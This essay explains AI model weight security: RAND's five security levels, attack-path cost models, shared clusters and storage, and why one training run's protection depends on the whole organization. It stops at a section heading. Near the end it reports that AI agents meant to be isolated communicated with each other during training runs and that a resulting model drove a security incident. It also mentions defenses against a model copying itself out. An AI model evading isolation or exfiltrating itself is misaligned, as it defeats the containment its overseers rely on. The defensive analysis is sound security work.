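# Why the Security of AI Model Weights Depends on the Whole Organization, Not the Single Training Run

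## What is being protected and how protection is graded

The weights of an AI model are the learned numbers that encode its abilities. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the limits its developer built around it, so AI companies and governments treat weight theft as a security problem of its own. A training run is a job, or a linked series of jobs, that produces a model's weights, and a large developer usually has more than one under way. Suppose a developer has twenty. Most will produce modest improvements or fail, but one may produce a model that could help its user attack computer networks or build a biological weapon, and the developer wants to guard that run more strictly than the others. This costs less than guarding all twenty strictly, but the runs probably share computers, code and staff accounts, and a thief who wants the guarded weights can start with any of these.

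### Why a theft is final

RAND, a US nonprofit research organization, singled out weights in its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) because they condense everything that went into a model. Training GPT-4 took an estimated thousands of GPU-years (one specialized chip working for a year) and a reported $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. A thief who copies the weights skips all of that and needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure of the model before training begins. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or pieces of words, and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. These are 2024 prices, but making a model costs so much more than running one that the argument hardly depends on the exact figures.

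Theft also takes away the developer's control over how the model is used. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, said such safeguards become "effectively meaningless" once users hold the weights. Cappos was describing models whose developers publish the weights, but a stolen copy puts its holder in the same position. Discussing theft in *Security*, a conference talk on data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that whoever has the weights can remove the safety fine-tuning, the additional training that makes a model decline harmful requests.

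A developer cannot recall stolen weights or alter a copy on somebody else's machine, whereas after most breaches a company can reset the password, revoke the key or patch the software. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had been "irreversibly leaked", citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

Those were public leaks, and there is less evidence of covert theft. Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, reported for Reuters in 2026 that few cases of malicious actors stealing weights are known. American developers complain far more often of distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of theirs. The small number of known thefts is weak reassurance, because many of the national security specialists RAND interviewed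 said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

A thief could also steal checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save during or after training so that a crashed job can resume and researchers can compare stages of the same model. A checkpoint from late in a run may be nearly as capable as the final version. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" of sensitive data among its 38 ways of getting at weights, and warns that a thief can succeed through such a copy even where security is otherwise comprehensive. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system, with strong controls on access and integrity. In May 2025, however, Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops,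 although she expected companies to move them back into data centers.

The defender's one natural advantage is the size of the weights. A frontier model, meaning one at or beyond the best of its time, has terabytes of weights, so a thief has to move a lot of data without anyone noticing. But an engineer can memorize a model's architecture and take it without copying any files.

### Five levels and the attackers behind them

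Calling a system secure means little without specifying the attacker. RAND therefore sorted attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and prior access available to each. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest class that a system at each level should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces both scales unchanged.

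| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough upper size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with limited security expertise, several days, $1,000, no existing infrastructure or access |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000, personal attack tools already in place |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million, major attack infrastructure; or an employee with far fewer resources but significant access |
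| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | 100 people from several professions, a year, $10 million, state resources such as legal cover |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, access built up over decades |

An attacker's budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. Moving a run from SL2 to SL3 is therefore a much bigger undertaking than a single step suggests, and it also changes the kind of opponent. RAND's threat model for SL2 leaves out insiders, although RAND notes that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company at SL2 therefore has no planned defense against its own engineers, though it has some against opportunistic hackers.

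RAND also makes weaker claims for the higher levels. An SL1 system can "likely thwart" amateur attempts, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations, and in 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet build one. RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, security companies and AI developers, then drew up a benchmark for each level that lists the minimum measures a conforming system would probably need. The specialists largely agreed on the contents of SL1 and SL2 but disagreed in principle about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND says the benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, so a company that claims SL4 is claiming a rough equivalence that outsiders may dispute.

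Few outsiders can check where developers stand, and the companies don't publish their security levels. In May 2025, Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry task force on SL5, gave her own estimate that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. She thought a few were perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some were much further behind. Her estimate is now more than a year old.

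RAND's scale dates from 2024, and two documents from 2026 build on it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, turns the top level into specific controls and keeps RAND's description of an attacker with 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the scale to algorithmic insights, the methods and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper to train. To distinguish the two assets, they rename RAND's original levels "weight security levels" and add five "insight security levels". From here on, SL1 to SL5 refer to the levels for weights.

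### Five places where weights need protection

Weights do not stay where the developer trained them. RAND's benchmarks cover five environments:

- model training;
- the research environment, where staff work with large models that are already trained, for example by fine-tuning them;
- internal deployment, in which the organization uses the model for its own work;
- public API deployment, in which customers send requests over the internet to a model on the developer's servers, and may fine-tune it there;
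- on-premises deployment, in which a separate organization runs the model independently.

One set of weights may pass through all five. Strict protection for the training job alone would end when the job finished, just as researchers began to study the weights and colleagues began to use them. Protecting a run therefore requires protecting its weights wherever they go next, and each move involves other people and software.

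RAND's definition of the research environment leaves out work on smaller models. That is reasonable for a study of frontier weights, because a thief gains little from a small experiment. But it leaves a gap for a developer with one important run and nineteen lesser ones, since many of the lesser runs may be work on smaller models. Their weights may need no protection, but the machines and accounts they use may need strong protection if the important run uses them too.

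### The case for guarding one run more strictly

The developer's plan in effect gives the suspect run a per-run tier, a level of protection assigned to one training run according to its expected or measured risk. The other nineteen runs stay at the organization baseline, the protection provided by the systems, staff and procedures shared by all of the developer's projects.

RAND's framework can be read as tying protection to the risk of each model. RAND offered its five levels as a way to discuss the needs of AI systems with different capabilities, and it excluded models whose weights don't need to be kept secret. In its chapter on scope, it anticipates that developers may one day choose security measures by each model's assessed risk, and it suggests applying the measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed yet. Company safety policies that tie stronger safeguards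 to capability thresholds follow a similar logic. On this view, the developer should treat its suspect run as dangerous until tests show otherwise.

Expense and lost productivity support the same conclusion. RAND found that the money and effort its measures require rise steeply with the security level, and that the SL4 and SL5 measures that most burden productivity and collaboration were also the most disputed. Some of its specialists wanted to cut the number of people with authorized access to weights to the low tens, while others thought so drastic a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A developer could perhaps accept that limit for one run, but twenty such access lists would slow the whole company. Thiergart, who advocates much stronger security, also warned that the extreme separation of information usual in government secrecy programs would reduce AI companies' productivity prohibitively.

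Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it reasonable for an organization to protect its weights at the fourth level and its algorithmic insights at the second, if it judges the weights to be the more likely target. This is an imperfect precedent for protecting two training runs at different levels. Weights are large files that a company can gather in a few places behind narrow interfaces, whereas insights are spread across code, documents and people's heads, so the two need partly different defenses. Two training runs are the same kind of asset and usually depend on the same defenses.

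### The claim to be tested

RAND defines each level as a property of a system, and a single run could in principle be such a system. But the SL2 benchmark begins with "The organization has implemented all controls from SL1", and each higher benchmark begins with the same requirement for the level below it. Read strictly, this means no run can reach SL4 inside a company that is otherwise at SL2. RAND did not intend its benchmarks as law, however, and the way an attack would proceed is a better reason to think that a run's security depends on the whole organization.

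Suppose a company's baseline is SL2 and it puts its suspect run in an SL4 tier. It encrypts the checkpoints, keeps them on dedicated storage and admits only fifteen named people. But the list of those people sits in the company-wide sign-on service, whose administrators work under SL2 protection. An OC3 criminal group, with ten professionals and a million dollars, takes over an administrator's account and adds a sixteenth name. The storage system then decrypts the checkpoints for the intruder as it would for any authorized user. The group does not need the staff or budget of a state operation, which SL4 is meant to stop. Security specialists call a chain of steps like this, from outside the organization to the weights, an attack path.

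Companies differ in how much access their baseline protection allows. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that, according to people familiar with the company, anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could see the technical details of many of its projects. Employees have this kind of access whichever project they work on, and a special tier for one project doesn't remove it unless the general rule also changes. The account relies on unnamed sources and concerns code rather than weights. OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and according to one of the sources, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026.

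The claim being tested is that a run's protection cannot rise far above the organization's baseline without separation. Separation means giving the run its own systems, staff and procedures wherever a compromise of the shared ones would expose its weights. In the example, a separate access list with its own administrators would close the path through the sign-on service, though other paths might remain open.

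The claim includes the word "far" because a tier without separation still gives some protection. A short access list keeps out a curious colleague who cannot change it, and encryption protects the weights on a stolen disk. The gain may be close to nothing against an attacker who can take over a shared system. The claim would be wrong if a developer could apply most of the measures that stop strong attackers to a single run while leaving the rest of the company unchanged. It would be true but matter little in practice if separation turned out to be cheap and quick, since the developer could then isolate its one suspect run and continue the other nineteen as before.

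## How shared systems limit the protection of a single run

The criminal group got past the SL4 tier through the company-wide sign-on service. That service is a shared dependency, meaning a system or person that several runs rely on and whose compromise would expose each of them. Two rules from computer security deal with such dependencies.

### Two rules about what a protected thing depends on

The older rule dates from 1975, when many people often worked on one expensive computer at once. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out principles for keeping those users' information safe from one another. Under their principle of least common mechanism, designers should minimize the machinery that users share and depend on. They gave two reasons. Information can pass between users through anything they share, and a mechanism that serves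 everyone has to satisfy even the most demanding user, which is harder than satisfying one or a few.

The same argument applies to training runs as to users. If twenty runs share a scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, the scheduler has to be secure enough for the one run that may produce a dangerous model, even though the other nineteen could use a less secure one.

The newer rule, the clean source principle, comes from the defense of corporate networks. Shamir (2024), in *The Security Principle Every Attacker Needs to Follow*, states it as "all security dependencies must be as trustworthy as the object being secured." His employer, SpecterOps, a security company that maps attack paths for its customers, later credited him with proposing the principle, but he wrote that Microsoft had already used it to design a protected environment for its customers' administrator accounts.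 Microsoft has since retired that design and, according to Shamir, kept the principle in its successor. Two of Microsoft's security laws are special cases of the principle: a computer is only as secure as its administrator is trustworthy, and encrypted data is only as secure as the decryption key.

Shamir thinks the principle uses "trustworthy" rather than "secure" partly because it covers people as well as machines. He also points out that control passes along a chain, so if a laptop's controller can control an administrator's account, and that account can control a server, then the laptop's controller can control the server. SpecterOps' *The Clean Source Principle and the Future of Identity Security* (2025) traces such a chain from a private code repository. Its users sign in through Entra, Microsoft's cloud identity service, and the company copies its Entra accounts from Active Directory,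 an older Microsoft system for managing staff accounts on a company's own network. An attacker who controls Active Directory can therefore reach the code, even if the repository's administrators never considered Active Directory when deciding who should have access.

Chains like this seem to be common. SpecterOps reports that in roughly 95 percent of the companies where it has installed its mapping software, the group containing all ordinary users had a path to the most powerful accounts in Active Directory. SpecterOps sells that software, and its customers are not a random sample of companies, let alone AI developers, so the figure is only a rough guide to the average corporate network.

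A developer can satisfy the clean source principle either by making every shared dependency as trustworthy as its most sensitive run requires, or by stopping that run from depending on shared systems, as Saltzer and Schroeder would advise. Shamir takes the first approach to an absurd extreme by imagining a company that makes all its staff domain administrators, who have full control of the company's accounts. In theory this satisfies the principle, provided that everyone is as trustworthy as an administrator. But all staff would then have to work only on hardened computers and stay off the internet, and nearly every organization would be unable to function.

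### The attacker's cheapest path

A small model can put numbers on the limit. Give every step of an attack path a cost, which stands for the attacker's money, time and risk together. The cost of a path is the sum of its steps, and a run's protection is the cost of the cheapest path to its weights:

protection of a run = the minimum, over all paths to its weights, of (the sum of the costs of the steps on that path)

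An attacker has to complete every step of a path, so the effort required for each step adds up. But the attacker needs only one path, so the path that takes the least total effort determines how well the weights are protected.

Suppose an attacker has two routes to the weights of the suspect run, run A. The figures for the effort each step takes are invented. On the team route, the attacker takes over the account of someone on run A's team (3 units) and gets the weights out through the weight interface, the software approved staff use to work with them (5), for a total of 8. On the shared route, the attacker starts with any employee's laptop (2), then gains the access of an identity administrator, who can change the company's accounts and permissions (5). The attacker uses that access to become an administrator of the cluster, the linked machines on which all the runs are trained (3), and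 copies the weights from storage (1), for a total of 11. Run A's protection is the lower total, 8.

The developer now requires two people to approve any sensitive action at run A's weight interface. This raises the difficulty of that step from 5 to 25 and of the team route from 8 to 28. Run A's protection rises only from 8 to 11, because the attacker switches to the shared route.

If the developer also raises the difficulty of the identity administrator's step from 5 to 25, for example by requiring dedicated computers and stricter checks for those administrators, the difficulty of the shared route becomes 31 and Run A's protection reaches 28.

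| What the developer changes | Team route | Shared route | Run A's protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| Two-person approval at run A's interface | 28 | 11 | 11 |
| Stronger protection for identity administrators | 8 | 31 | 8 |
| Both | 28 | 31 | 28 |

Stronger protection for identity administrators alone does nothing for run A, because the team route is still open at 8. A developer who judged either measure alone might consider it a poor investment, but together they more than triple run A's protection.

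The identity measure also makes the shared route harder for the other nineteen runs, at no further expense. How much each run gains depends on its own team route. A run with a team route of 15 goes from 11 to 15, while a run with a team route of 8 stays at 8 until its own interface improves. Because the shared route is already harder to use, any later improvement to that interface will count fully toward the run's protection.

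Strengthening the steps that belong to one run alone cannot raise that run's protection above the difficulty of the easiest path that avoids those steps. In the example, this limit was 11 for run A. It came entirely from systems that serve every run, so a stricter tier for run A would not have raised it.

The developer could try to raise the ceiling by having storage release the weights only to run A's interface, so that a cluster administrator could no longer copy them directly. The old shared route would then end with the 25-unit interface step instead of the 1-unit storage step and would take 35 units in total. But an attacker who controls an identity administrator can add two accounts to run A's team and use one to approve the other's request. With both approvals, the interface step takes only its original 5 units, and the whole path takes 2 + 5 + 5 = 12. Protection rises by only one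 unit, from 11 to 12, because the approval rule depends on the identity system.

RAND's SL3 calls for at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code, and RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass this rule by using a feature that forces changes through, accessing the files directly or exploiting an existing flaw. A run-specific control therefore helps only to the extent that every access path must go through it, and the systems it depends on must be at least as hard to take over as the control is to defeat. One way to meet both conditions is an enclave, a part of the organization with its own boundary and systems.

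### Where the model is too simple

Nobody knows what an attack really costs, and Saltzer and Schroeder already doubted that designers could calculate it. An analyst can work out how long it takes to try every four-letter password, but attackers usually defeat a system by finding an error in it, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. RAND adds that cost estimates for strong attackers tend to be too high. An analyst might estimate that a tool for breaking into the Chrome browser costs $500,000, but a state that already owns one pays far less to use it again.

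For the same reason, adding up the costs of each step along a path can overstate the attacker's total. Zero-days are flaws that a program's maker doesn't yet know about, and buyers have paid between $10,000 and $2.5 million for one, according to RAND. If one zero-day works on both the employee's laptop and the cluster administrator's, the attacker buys it once and completes two steps. RAND distinguishes sharply between an attacker with 2 zero-days and one with 50, because the larger stock can defeat monitoring software and a modest number of extra defenses. For an attacker with that many, long paths may be hardly more expensive than short ones. The shared route looked expensive mostly because it had four steps, so this strengthens the case against relying on run A's interface alone.

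The difficulty of an attack also depends on where the attacker starts. An employee already has a laptop, which lowers the difficulty of the shared route from 11 to 9. A member of run A's team also has an account, so the team route has a difficulty of only 5. Two-person approval does far more against that person than against an outsider, since it raises the team route to 25 and leaves the shared route, at 9, as the easiest way in. A company that worries mainly about a careless or impulsive colleague on run A's team could reasonably introduce the approval rule first, even though it barely slows down an outside group skilled at targeting administrators.

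Uncertainty about costs also helps an attacker who can find out which route is cheapest. Suppose each of two routes is equally likely to cost 5 or 15, independently of the other, so each costs 10 on average. An attacker who knows which is cheaper pays 15 only when both are expensive, which happens one time in four, and so pays 7.5 on average. An attacker who has to guess pays 10 on average. With four such routes, the informed attacker's average falls to about 5.6, while the guessing attacker's stays at 10. Each additional shared system that leads to the weights tends to work like another route, so the developer with the most connections gains most by hiding them from attackers.

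Attackers' ignorance of a system therefore helps protect it, and RAND includes some measures that preserve that ignorance. The SL4 benchmark treats details of the weight security system as sensitive information and adds monitoring systems that most employees cannot see. But RAND also advises developers, from SL3 upward, to assume that attackers may have spent more time studying the system than the people who built it. A developer that counts on attackers missing the easier route is poorly protected against the best-prepared ones, whom a special tier is meant to stop.

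The risk of detection can make a path harder than its steps suggest. If an attacker has a one in ten chance of being noticed at each step, 81 percent of attempts get through the two steps of the team route undetected, compared with about 66 percent for the four steps of the shared route. An attacker who fears exposure may therefore prefer a short, difficult path to a long, easy one. The model leaves out this effect, which helps defenders because they can place alarms along shared routes without blocking them. RAND suggests decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights on a badly protected server that no employee has reason to touch, though it notes that many experts think decoys don't work.

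However, alarms have to sound before an attacker takes the weights. RAND reports that most of the groups it calls advanced persistent threats, such as state-backed hacking teams, stay inside their targets undetected for years. Like the approval rule, an alarm at run A's interface also misses anyone who reaches the weights another way.

Independent layers of defense are the strongest objection to the idea that the weakest route alone determines security. RAND's upper benchmarks call for two such layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each believed to hold even if attackers have completely undermined all the others. If an attacker has to get through every layer on every route, the effort required adds up. A developer could use such layers to make one run much more secure than the rest of the company.

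Two layers of security protect a run much better if they fail independently. In that case, if each has a 10 percent chance of failing against a given attacker, both fail 1 percent of the time. But if both layers check permissions in the same identity system, and the attacker has a 5 percent chance of taking over that system, the chance of theft rises to about 6 percent. Making one layer ten times stronger lowers it only to about 5.1 percent, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the identity system. RAND guards against this by having reviewers test each layer separately and count the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system's security, so a run with two layers that share an administrator would not pass.

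So the model estimates the cost of an attack poorly, and a developer shouldn't use it to choose between a team route at 28 and a shared route at 31. It is useful for showing which controls an attacker can avoid, because that depends on how the systems connect, which a developer can find out with much more confidence.

### RAND's evidence for a shared baseline

RAND did not use a formal cost model, but its benchmarks rest on similar reasoning. It defines five cumulative classes of attacker, each with all the abilities of the weaker ones. A state intelligence service can exploit unpatched software or send a deceptive email just as an amateur can, and it has no reason to use an expensive method where a cheap one works. Each benchmark therefore includes all the controls of the lower levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept this cumulative structure in their five levels for algorithmic insights.

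RAND asked experts how likely each class of operation would be to succeed with each of the 38 ways of getting at weights. It then placed most measures at the lowest security level where attackers could plausibly use the method the measure protects against. The measures at SL1 and SL2 therefore mostly protect against methods that weak attackers can already use on a company without those measures.

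RAND generally recommends that an organization bring one level to maturity before spending on the next. It makes an exception for organizations that have to climb several levels within a few years. They may need to start on measures that take a long time to build while they are still working on the lower levels. A developer with a suspect run could use this exception to begin parts of SL4 for that run now, but it would still have to finish the lower levels.

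RAND also says that a developer cannot make up for weakness in one area with strength in another. It sorts the 38 methods into nine categories, from running unauthorized code to physical break-ins and recruiting employees, and warns that methods from different categories often act as independent paths to the weights. Spending more on software defenses does not stop an intruder who walks through an unlocked door or a foreign service that blackmails an engineer, because neither takes the path that the spending protects.

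RAND's plainest example is a less secure copy of the weights. Some copies are deliberate, such as backups or a research team's local files, but the security team either doesn't know about them or hasn't protected them properly. Others are accidental, such as checkpoints left over from training or a temporary copy that a researcher forgot to delete. RAND cites Uber, where attackers got user data through database backups in a less protected environment outside the live service. It also cites the theft of a laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee kept records on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. Neither case involved AI, but in both, the main defenses did not cover the place where the data was exposed.

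To prevent this, RAND's SL2 benchmark calls on the organization either to block copies that break its rules or to search its internal network for them regularly. A search that protects run A has to cover the whole network, including the machines of people on other projects, because a stray copy of the run's weights could be on any of them.

### Counting RAND's measures

RAND's overview tables show roughly how much of each security level a developer could confine to one run. Every table has a "Weight Security" category, which covers the storage of weights, access to them, monitoring and the physical protection of the machines that hold them. Another large category covers the network and sensitive assets other than weights, including employees' devices, passwords, software updates and suppliers. The remaining categories include staff training and screening, testing, the security team and general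 company policies.

The count below treats each line of the tables as one measure and leaves out the line that requires the earlier levels.

| Level | Weight Security | Network and other assets | All other categories | Total | Share under Weight Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 5 | 17 | 4 | 26 | 19% |
| SL2 | 8 | 17 | 15 | 40 | 20% |
| SL3 | 17 | 8 | 15 | 40 | 43% |
| SL4 | 12 | 10 | 19 | 41 | 29% |
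| SL5 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 17 | 59% |

Weight Security accounts for 52 of the 164 measures, or just under a third. The first two levels consist mostly of general company security. At SL2, RAND mainly wants the company to apply basic security everywhere. Weight Security's share doubles at SL3, where RAND introduces restricted interfaces and aims to reduce the number of people with access. The share is highest at SL5, but that level adds only 17 measures to the 147 an organization should already have.

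A developer at SL2 that wants one run at SL4 would need the 81 measures that SL3 and SL4 add, 29 of which come under Weight Security. If the category names were a reliable guide, the developer could apply those 29 to the one run but would have to introduce the other 52 across the company.

The category names are only a partial guide to what the measures protect, because some measures under Weight Security cover much more than the weights. At SL1, the access controls also cover the company's code and its main data storage. At SL3, the category includes two US government standards for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information, which apply to a contractor's systems generally. Three more SL3 measures require guards and regular searches at data centers, which protect every run in the building. Without these five, Weight Security would contain 12 of the 40 measures at SL3 instead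 of 17.

The categories also blur in the other direction. At SL4, several measures outside Weight Security concern only the weights or the protected area around them. RAND lists four of these under testing: trying to smuggle weights out by software, trying to smuggle them out by hand, searching for new attacks on the weight interface, and physically testing the protected area. It lists a ban on access by outsiders under personnel, and secrecy about the weight security system under company policy. Adding these six measures and the two SL4 measures that defend the model against malicious queries raises the number that a developer could apply to a single run from 12 to 20 out of 41.

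Even by this generous count, about half of the SL4 measures must be carried out by the organization, and some of those make no sense for a single run. RAND wants the company to vet its investors so that none can press it to weaken its security, and investors own a share of the whole company. It also wants a security team of about 100 people with the power to overrule product managers and executives. A developer could assign that team to one run, but executives who accepted its decisions there would be changing how the company is governed.

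A count of measures also treats a screen lock and an insider threat program as equals. The count would mislead if a few of the weight measures provided most of the protection, and RAND's experts could not rule that out. They agreed more readily on which measures belong at each level than on which matter most. They did agree overwhelmingly on the importance of confidential computing and of modern, well-built security foundations. Confidential computing keeps weights encrypted outside a protected area of the chip, and a developer could in principle introduce it for one run. Security foundations let a security team see and control what happens across its systems, and the more advanced measures work less well without them.

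## Shared clusters, storage and network boundaries

In the example, the shared route to run A went through a cluster administrator and a storage service. A real developer's runs share many more systems, and the easiest way to find them is to follow one checkpoint of run A from the chips that produce it to the people who use the model.

### The path of one checkpoint

Run A starts as a job on a cluster. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) reports that the company used Kubernetes to manage jobs on its research supercomputers. Kubernetes runs jobs in containers, which package a program with the files it needs and keep it apart from other programs on the same machine. The containers on a machine normally share one operating system, so whoever controls it can access all of them. Run A may have its machines to itself while it trains, but the scheduler, the standard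 operating system setup and the administrators who maintain both also serve the other nineteen runs.

During training, the weights are held unencrypted in the memory of many accelerators, the specialized chips that do the calculations, because the chips need the plain numbers to compute. The accelerators constantly exchange data over the network fabric, the fast links and switches that join them. Thiergart and colleagues want these links encrypted at SL5 so that somebody who taps one learns nothing. Without encryption, anyone who intercepts the traffic may be able to piece together parts of run A's weights, and other runs use the same switches.

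The training job periodically saves a checkpoint to storage. In 2024 OpenAI kept research weights in storage accounts on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and reached them over private links. Researchers needed approval from several people to get access, which expired after a set time. A developer could tighten rules like these for run A alone, but OpenAI's research environment relied on a single sign-on service, Microsoft's Entra, and a single internal program, AccessManager, which sent each request to the right approvers. OpenAI may have started encrypting the checkpoints themselves later, since *Security Engineer*, a job advertisement online in February 2026, listed checkpoint encryption among the infrastructure security team's projects. According to a similar advertisement, that team was responsible for both research and production systems, from the machines' firmware to the ways of reaching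 the weights.

Staff next evaluate what the model can do. A test job loads the checkpoint onto another set of machines, often with tools that let the model write and run programs. To find out how dangerous run A's model is, the developer has to load the weights close to code that nobody has reviewed. RAND argued that most uses of weights don't require free read access to the whole file, so evaluators could send questions through a restricted interface and get back only the answers. Evaluators of every other model would probably use the same interface, unless the developer built a separate one for run A.

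Fine-tuning and interpretability research, the study of how a model works inside, both need more than the model's answers, and fine-tuning also changes the weights. Each fine-tuned version may add a full-size copy, so ten versions of a 2-terabyte model could take up 20 terabytes, and a thief might need only one of them. Thiergart and colleagues would confine all of this work to an enclave and ban interactive coding there, so that only tested and signed code could run next to the weights. That is a large demand, because researchers commonly explore a model by writing a few lines of code, looking at the result and trying again.

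Finally, colleagues use the model for their own work, and the weights go onto inference servers, the machines that answer requests. If the developer also sells the model, copies may end up at other companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services, and that the developer may not have operational control over the machines. If a protection tier followed run A's weights this far, it would have to apply to another company's staff.

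### Why developers pool their machines

A developer could avoid much of this sharing by giving run A its own cluster, but developers prefer to pool their machines because demand for chips keeps changing. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic was running Claude on a million of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, most of them serving users. In the evening, Anthropic switched some of the chips to training runs, then paused those runs during the day when requests picked up again. Pausing a run without losing work requires saving its state, so a run on this schedule probably leaves a new checkpoint every morning. The same machines also alternate between a model the public already uses and one that may not have been tested for dangerous abilities.

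Anthropic's prospectus similarly calls compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026, at least an estimated 66 percent went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27 percent to serving customers. The filing doesn't explain how the company decides the split.

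Experiments take much of the computing used for research. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu estimated that the final runs behind OpenAI's released models took 9.6 percent of the roughly $5 billion the company spent on research computing in 2024. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6 and 12.3 percent. The rest of the spending went to trial runs at various scales, generating artificial training data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

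These estimates are rough. Denain and Wu took the Chinese companies' total spending from their stock market filings, then estimated the cost of each final run from its estimated number of calculations, the chips' likely efficiency and a range of rental prices. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. The percentages also measure spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often, through failed jobs and debugging, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computing than of the cost. The OpenAI figure is two years old. Even if the true share were twice as high, most research computing would go to work other than the final runs.

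Run A's final training would tie up only a modest part of the developer's machines, so a separate cluster for it looks affordable. But the trial runs that prepared it belong to the larger share of research spending, along with many jobs that nobody would think of guarding. Attackers could start from many of those jobs, some of which may handle weights nearly as capable as run A's.

Pooling chips can cut the number a developer needs almost in half. Suppose each of the twenty projects needs 1,000 chips in one week out of four and 100 chips in the others, with busy weeks falling at random and independently across projects. If each project had its own cluster, big enough for its busiest week, the developer would need 20,000 chips. A single pool of 10,100 chips can supply nine busy projects and eleven quiet ones, which is enough in about 98.6 percent of weeks.

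Separating only run A takes far fewer chips than separating every project. Run A would need its own cluster of 1,000 chips, and a pool of 10,000 would cover the other nineteen projects slightly more reliably than before. That makes 11,000 chips in total, about 9 percent more than full pooling. The increase would be larger if run A were much bigger than the others, because its cluster would be mostly idle while staff examined a checkpoint. Projects' busy weeks also tend to coincide before a product launch, which reduces the benefit of pooling. On these numbers, the chips saved by pooling explain why developers share by default, but they don't rule out an exception for one run. The other systems along the checkpoint's path are harder to duplicate.

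### Isolation between jobs

If run A stays in the pool, its safety depends on the barriers between jobs. In 2024 OpenAI used Kubernetes rules to limit what each user and job could do, and further policies to restrict a container's privileges and network connections. For some higher-risk tasks, it added gVisor, software that isolates a container more strongly. It also allowed exceptions, with other safeguards to compensate, because research changes quickly.

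Many companies build these barriers from the same software. Cisco (2026) announced that OpenAI had chosen network security technology from Isovalent, which Cisco bought, and that every major cloud company uses the technology's open-source core, Cilium, in its own managed Kubernetes service. Cisco sells the product, so it has an interest in advertising the choice. Wide use means that many engineers look for flaws in Cilium, but if Cisco's account is right, a flaw they all missed could weaken the separation between projects at OpenAI and in the clouds it rents from at the same time.

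OpenAI reported that AI agents it had meant to isolate were able to communicate with one another in training runs it began in May and June 2026.

One of the models from those runs later drove a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI first responded by pausing the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then opened a more limited way of running code and reviewed the paused jobs one by one. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for every job that executes untrusted code, including code written by a model, whereas the 2024 account mentioned it only for some higher-risk tasks. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, the permissions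 an account holds all the time.

OpenAI designed the new network controls so that taking over one job or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. This adds at least one step to every attack path that runs through a shared service, though an attacker with many zero-days may find that step easy.

OpenAI also created something close to a protection tier for one family of models. It had found that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical cyberattack abilities, and required its strictest safeguards for work on Astra and all other work related to cyberattacks. In mid-August 2026, some Astra training and testing met the new standard, but a significant number of jobs remained paused until staff moved them to the improved environments. OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought great cost and delays to its frontier research.

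So a developer can hold some jobs to a higher standard than the rest, but OpenAI did it by rebuilding shared infrastructure and moving the sensitive jobs, rather than by adding a few controls around Astra where it was. This evidence is indirect, because the account is the company's own and the safeguards are mainly meant to contain models rather than keep thieves out. However, Thiergart and colleagues expect defenses against a state's hackers to overlap substantially with defenses against an AI model that tries to copy itself out.

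### Machines that belong to someone else

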